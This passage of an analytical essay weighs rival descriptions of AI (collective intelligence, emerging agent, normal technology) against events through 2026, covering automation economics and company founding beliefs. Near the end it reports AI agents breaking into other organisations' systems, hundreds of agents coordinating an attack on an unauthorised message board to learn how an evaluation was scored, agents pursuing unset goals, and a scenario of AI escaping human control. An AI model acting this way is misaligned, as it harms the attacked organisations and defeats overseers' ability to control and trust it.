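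This doesn't contradict the manifesto, which accepts that machines should do alone whatever they do reliably. But even a company with this mission has to compete on autonomy. The mission may also follow from the company's market position. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company is focusing on customisation instead of trying to beat OpenAI and Anthropic on benchmarks, which gives it a commercial reason to argue that benchmarks measure the wrong thing.

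Customisation also creates a problem for workers. If a restaurant trains a model on how its chef works, the restaurant owns the model. Recruiters at JP Morgan Chase taught a machine their criteria, and the bank then automated the assessment.

### Cost and competition

Critics of premise 4 argue that prices will determine what gets built, whatever anyone calls AI. Suppose one careers service pays $8 for an adviser to revise a letter with a model, and another pays 50 cents for an agent to do it alone. If applicants can't tell the letters apart, the first service will lose its customers, even if its managers believe in augmentation. On this argument, beliefs can determine the design only where the options cost about the same, where customers will pay for a person, or where the law requires one.

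Those exceptions are large, and beliefs affect their size, since voters and legislators decide what the law requires. Founders' beliefs have also shaped AI companies. According to Farrell, OpenAI's founders said they adopted a non-profit structure because commercial incentives might lead developers to risk human extinction, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they feared it was becoming too greedy and careless. These may be the clearest cases of a description of AI changing what people built. The description was of a dangerous superhuman agent, though, and both companies now compete to build more autonomous systems. The founders' beliefs changed how they organised their companies more than they changed the direction of the technology.

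The critics also object that "we get to choose" presents a hope as a fact. A junior recruiter can't choose whether her employer buys an AI agent, and the employer may have little choice either. On Line Opinion's *Collective AI* (2026) moves from description to policy in the way the critics have in mind. In it, Adam Riccoboni, whose company sells AI systems, writes that "if Collective AI is the right frame", governments should spread the gains, protect apprenticeships and teach judgement. The proposals are sensible, but someone who expected mass automation could support all of them, perhaps more urgently. Lanier avoids the objection because he recommends his description only for its effects.

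### Two rival descriptions

This framing's two main competitors date from 2025. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues, describes AI as an emerging agent. In their scenario, companies use AI to speed up AI research until, within a few years, it exceeds human intelligence and begins to escape human control. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and computers. They expect organisations to take a long time to use AI well. To show how slowly organisations change, Farrell repeats their observation that air traffic control still relies partly on mid-twentieth-century technology.

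| Description | What had fitted it by December 2026 | What had not |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging agent | AI agents hacked outside organisations; employers hired fewer young people in exposed jobs | DeepMind reported in October that its progress had not sped up significantly |
| Normal technology | No jump in graduate unemployment; people used Claude for far fewer tasks than models could do in theory | Agents that pursued goals nobody had set them |
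| Collective intelligence | Lawsuits between writers and AI companies; proofs that connected distant fields | Models made discoveries in mathematics that its proponents had thought very far off |

The hacking is the best evidence for the view of AI as an agent. Nguyen and colleagues note that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems in 2026. METR, an independent evaluator, found in August that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined one attack after communicating on an unauthorised message board. Their main aim seemed to be learning how an evaluation was scored. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that resilient institutions should expect security failures like this. That is a reasonable policy response, but the agents organised the attack themselves, which few earlier technologies have done.

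*AI 2027* has done less well on speed. In its scenario, AI assistants make a leading company's algorithmic progress 50 per cent faster by early 2026. DeepMind's October report counts against that, though DeepMind's chief has since been more positive. The scenario's most dramatic events happen in 2027 and later, so they remain untested. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast is also hard to test so soon, because after 20 months a technology that takes decades to transform the economy may look much the same as one that takes five years.

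Farrell thinks both sides overlook how markets and bureaucracies have already transformed society. He borrows Shalizi's argument that the Singularity, the point at which technology outruns prediction, began with the Industrial Revolution. This view draws attention to who gains and loses from each change, but it gives no dates and few testable predictions. A government that had relied on it alone in 2025 would have been well prepared for the lawsuits over training data, but not for hundreds of agents attacking another company's computers.
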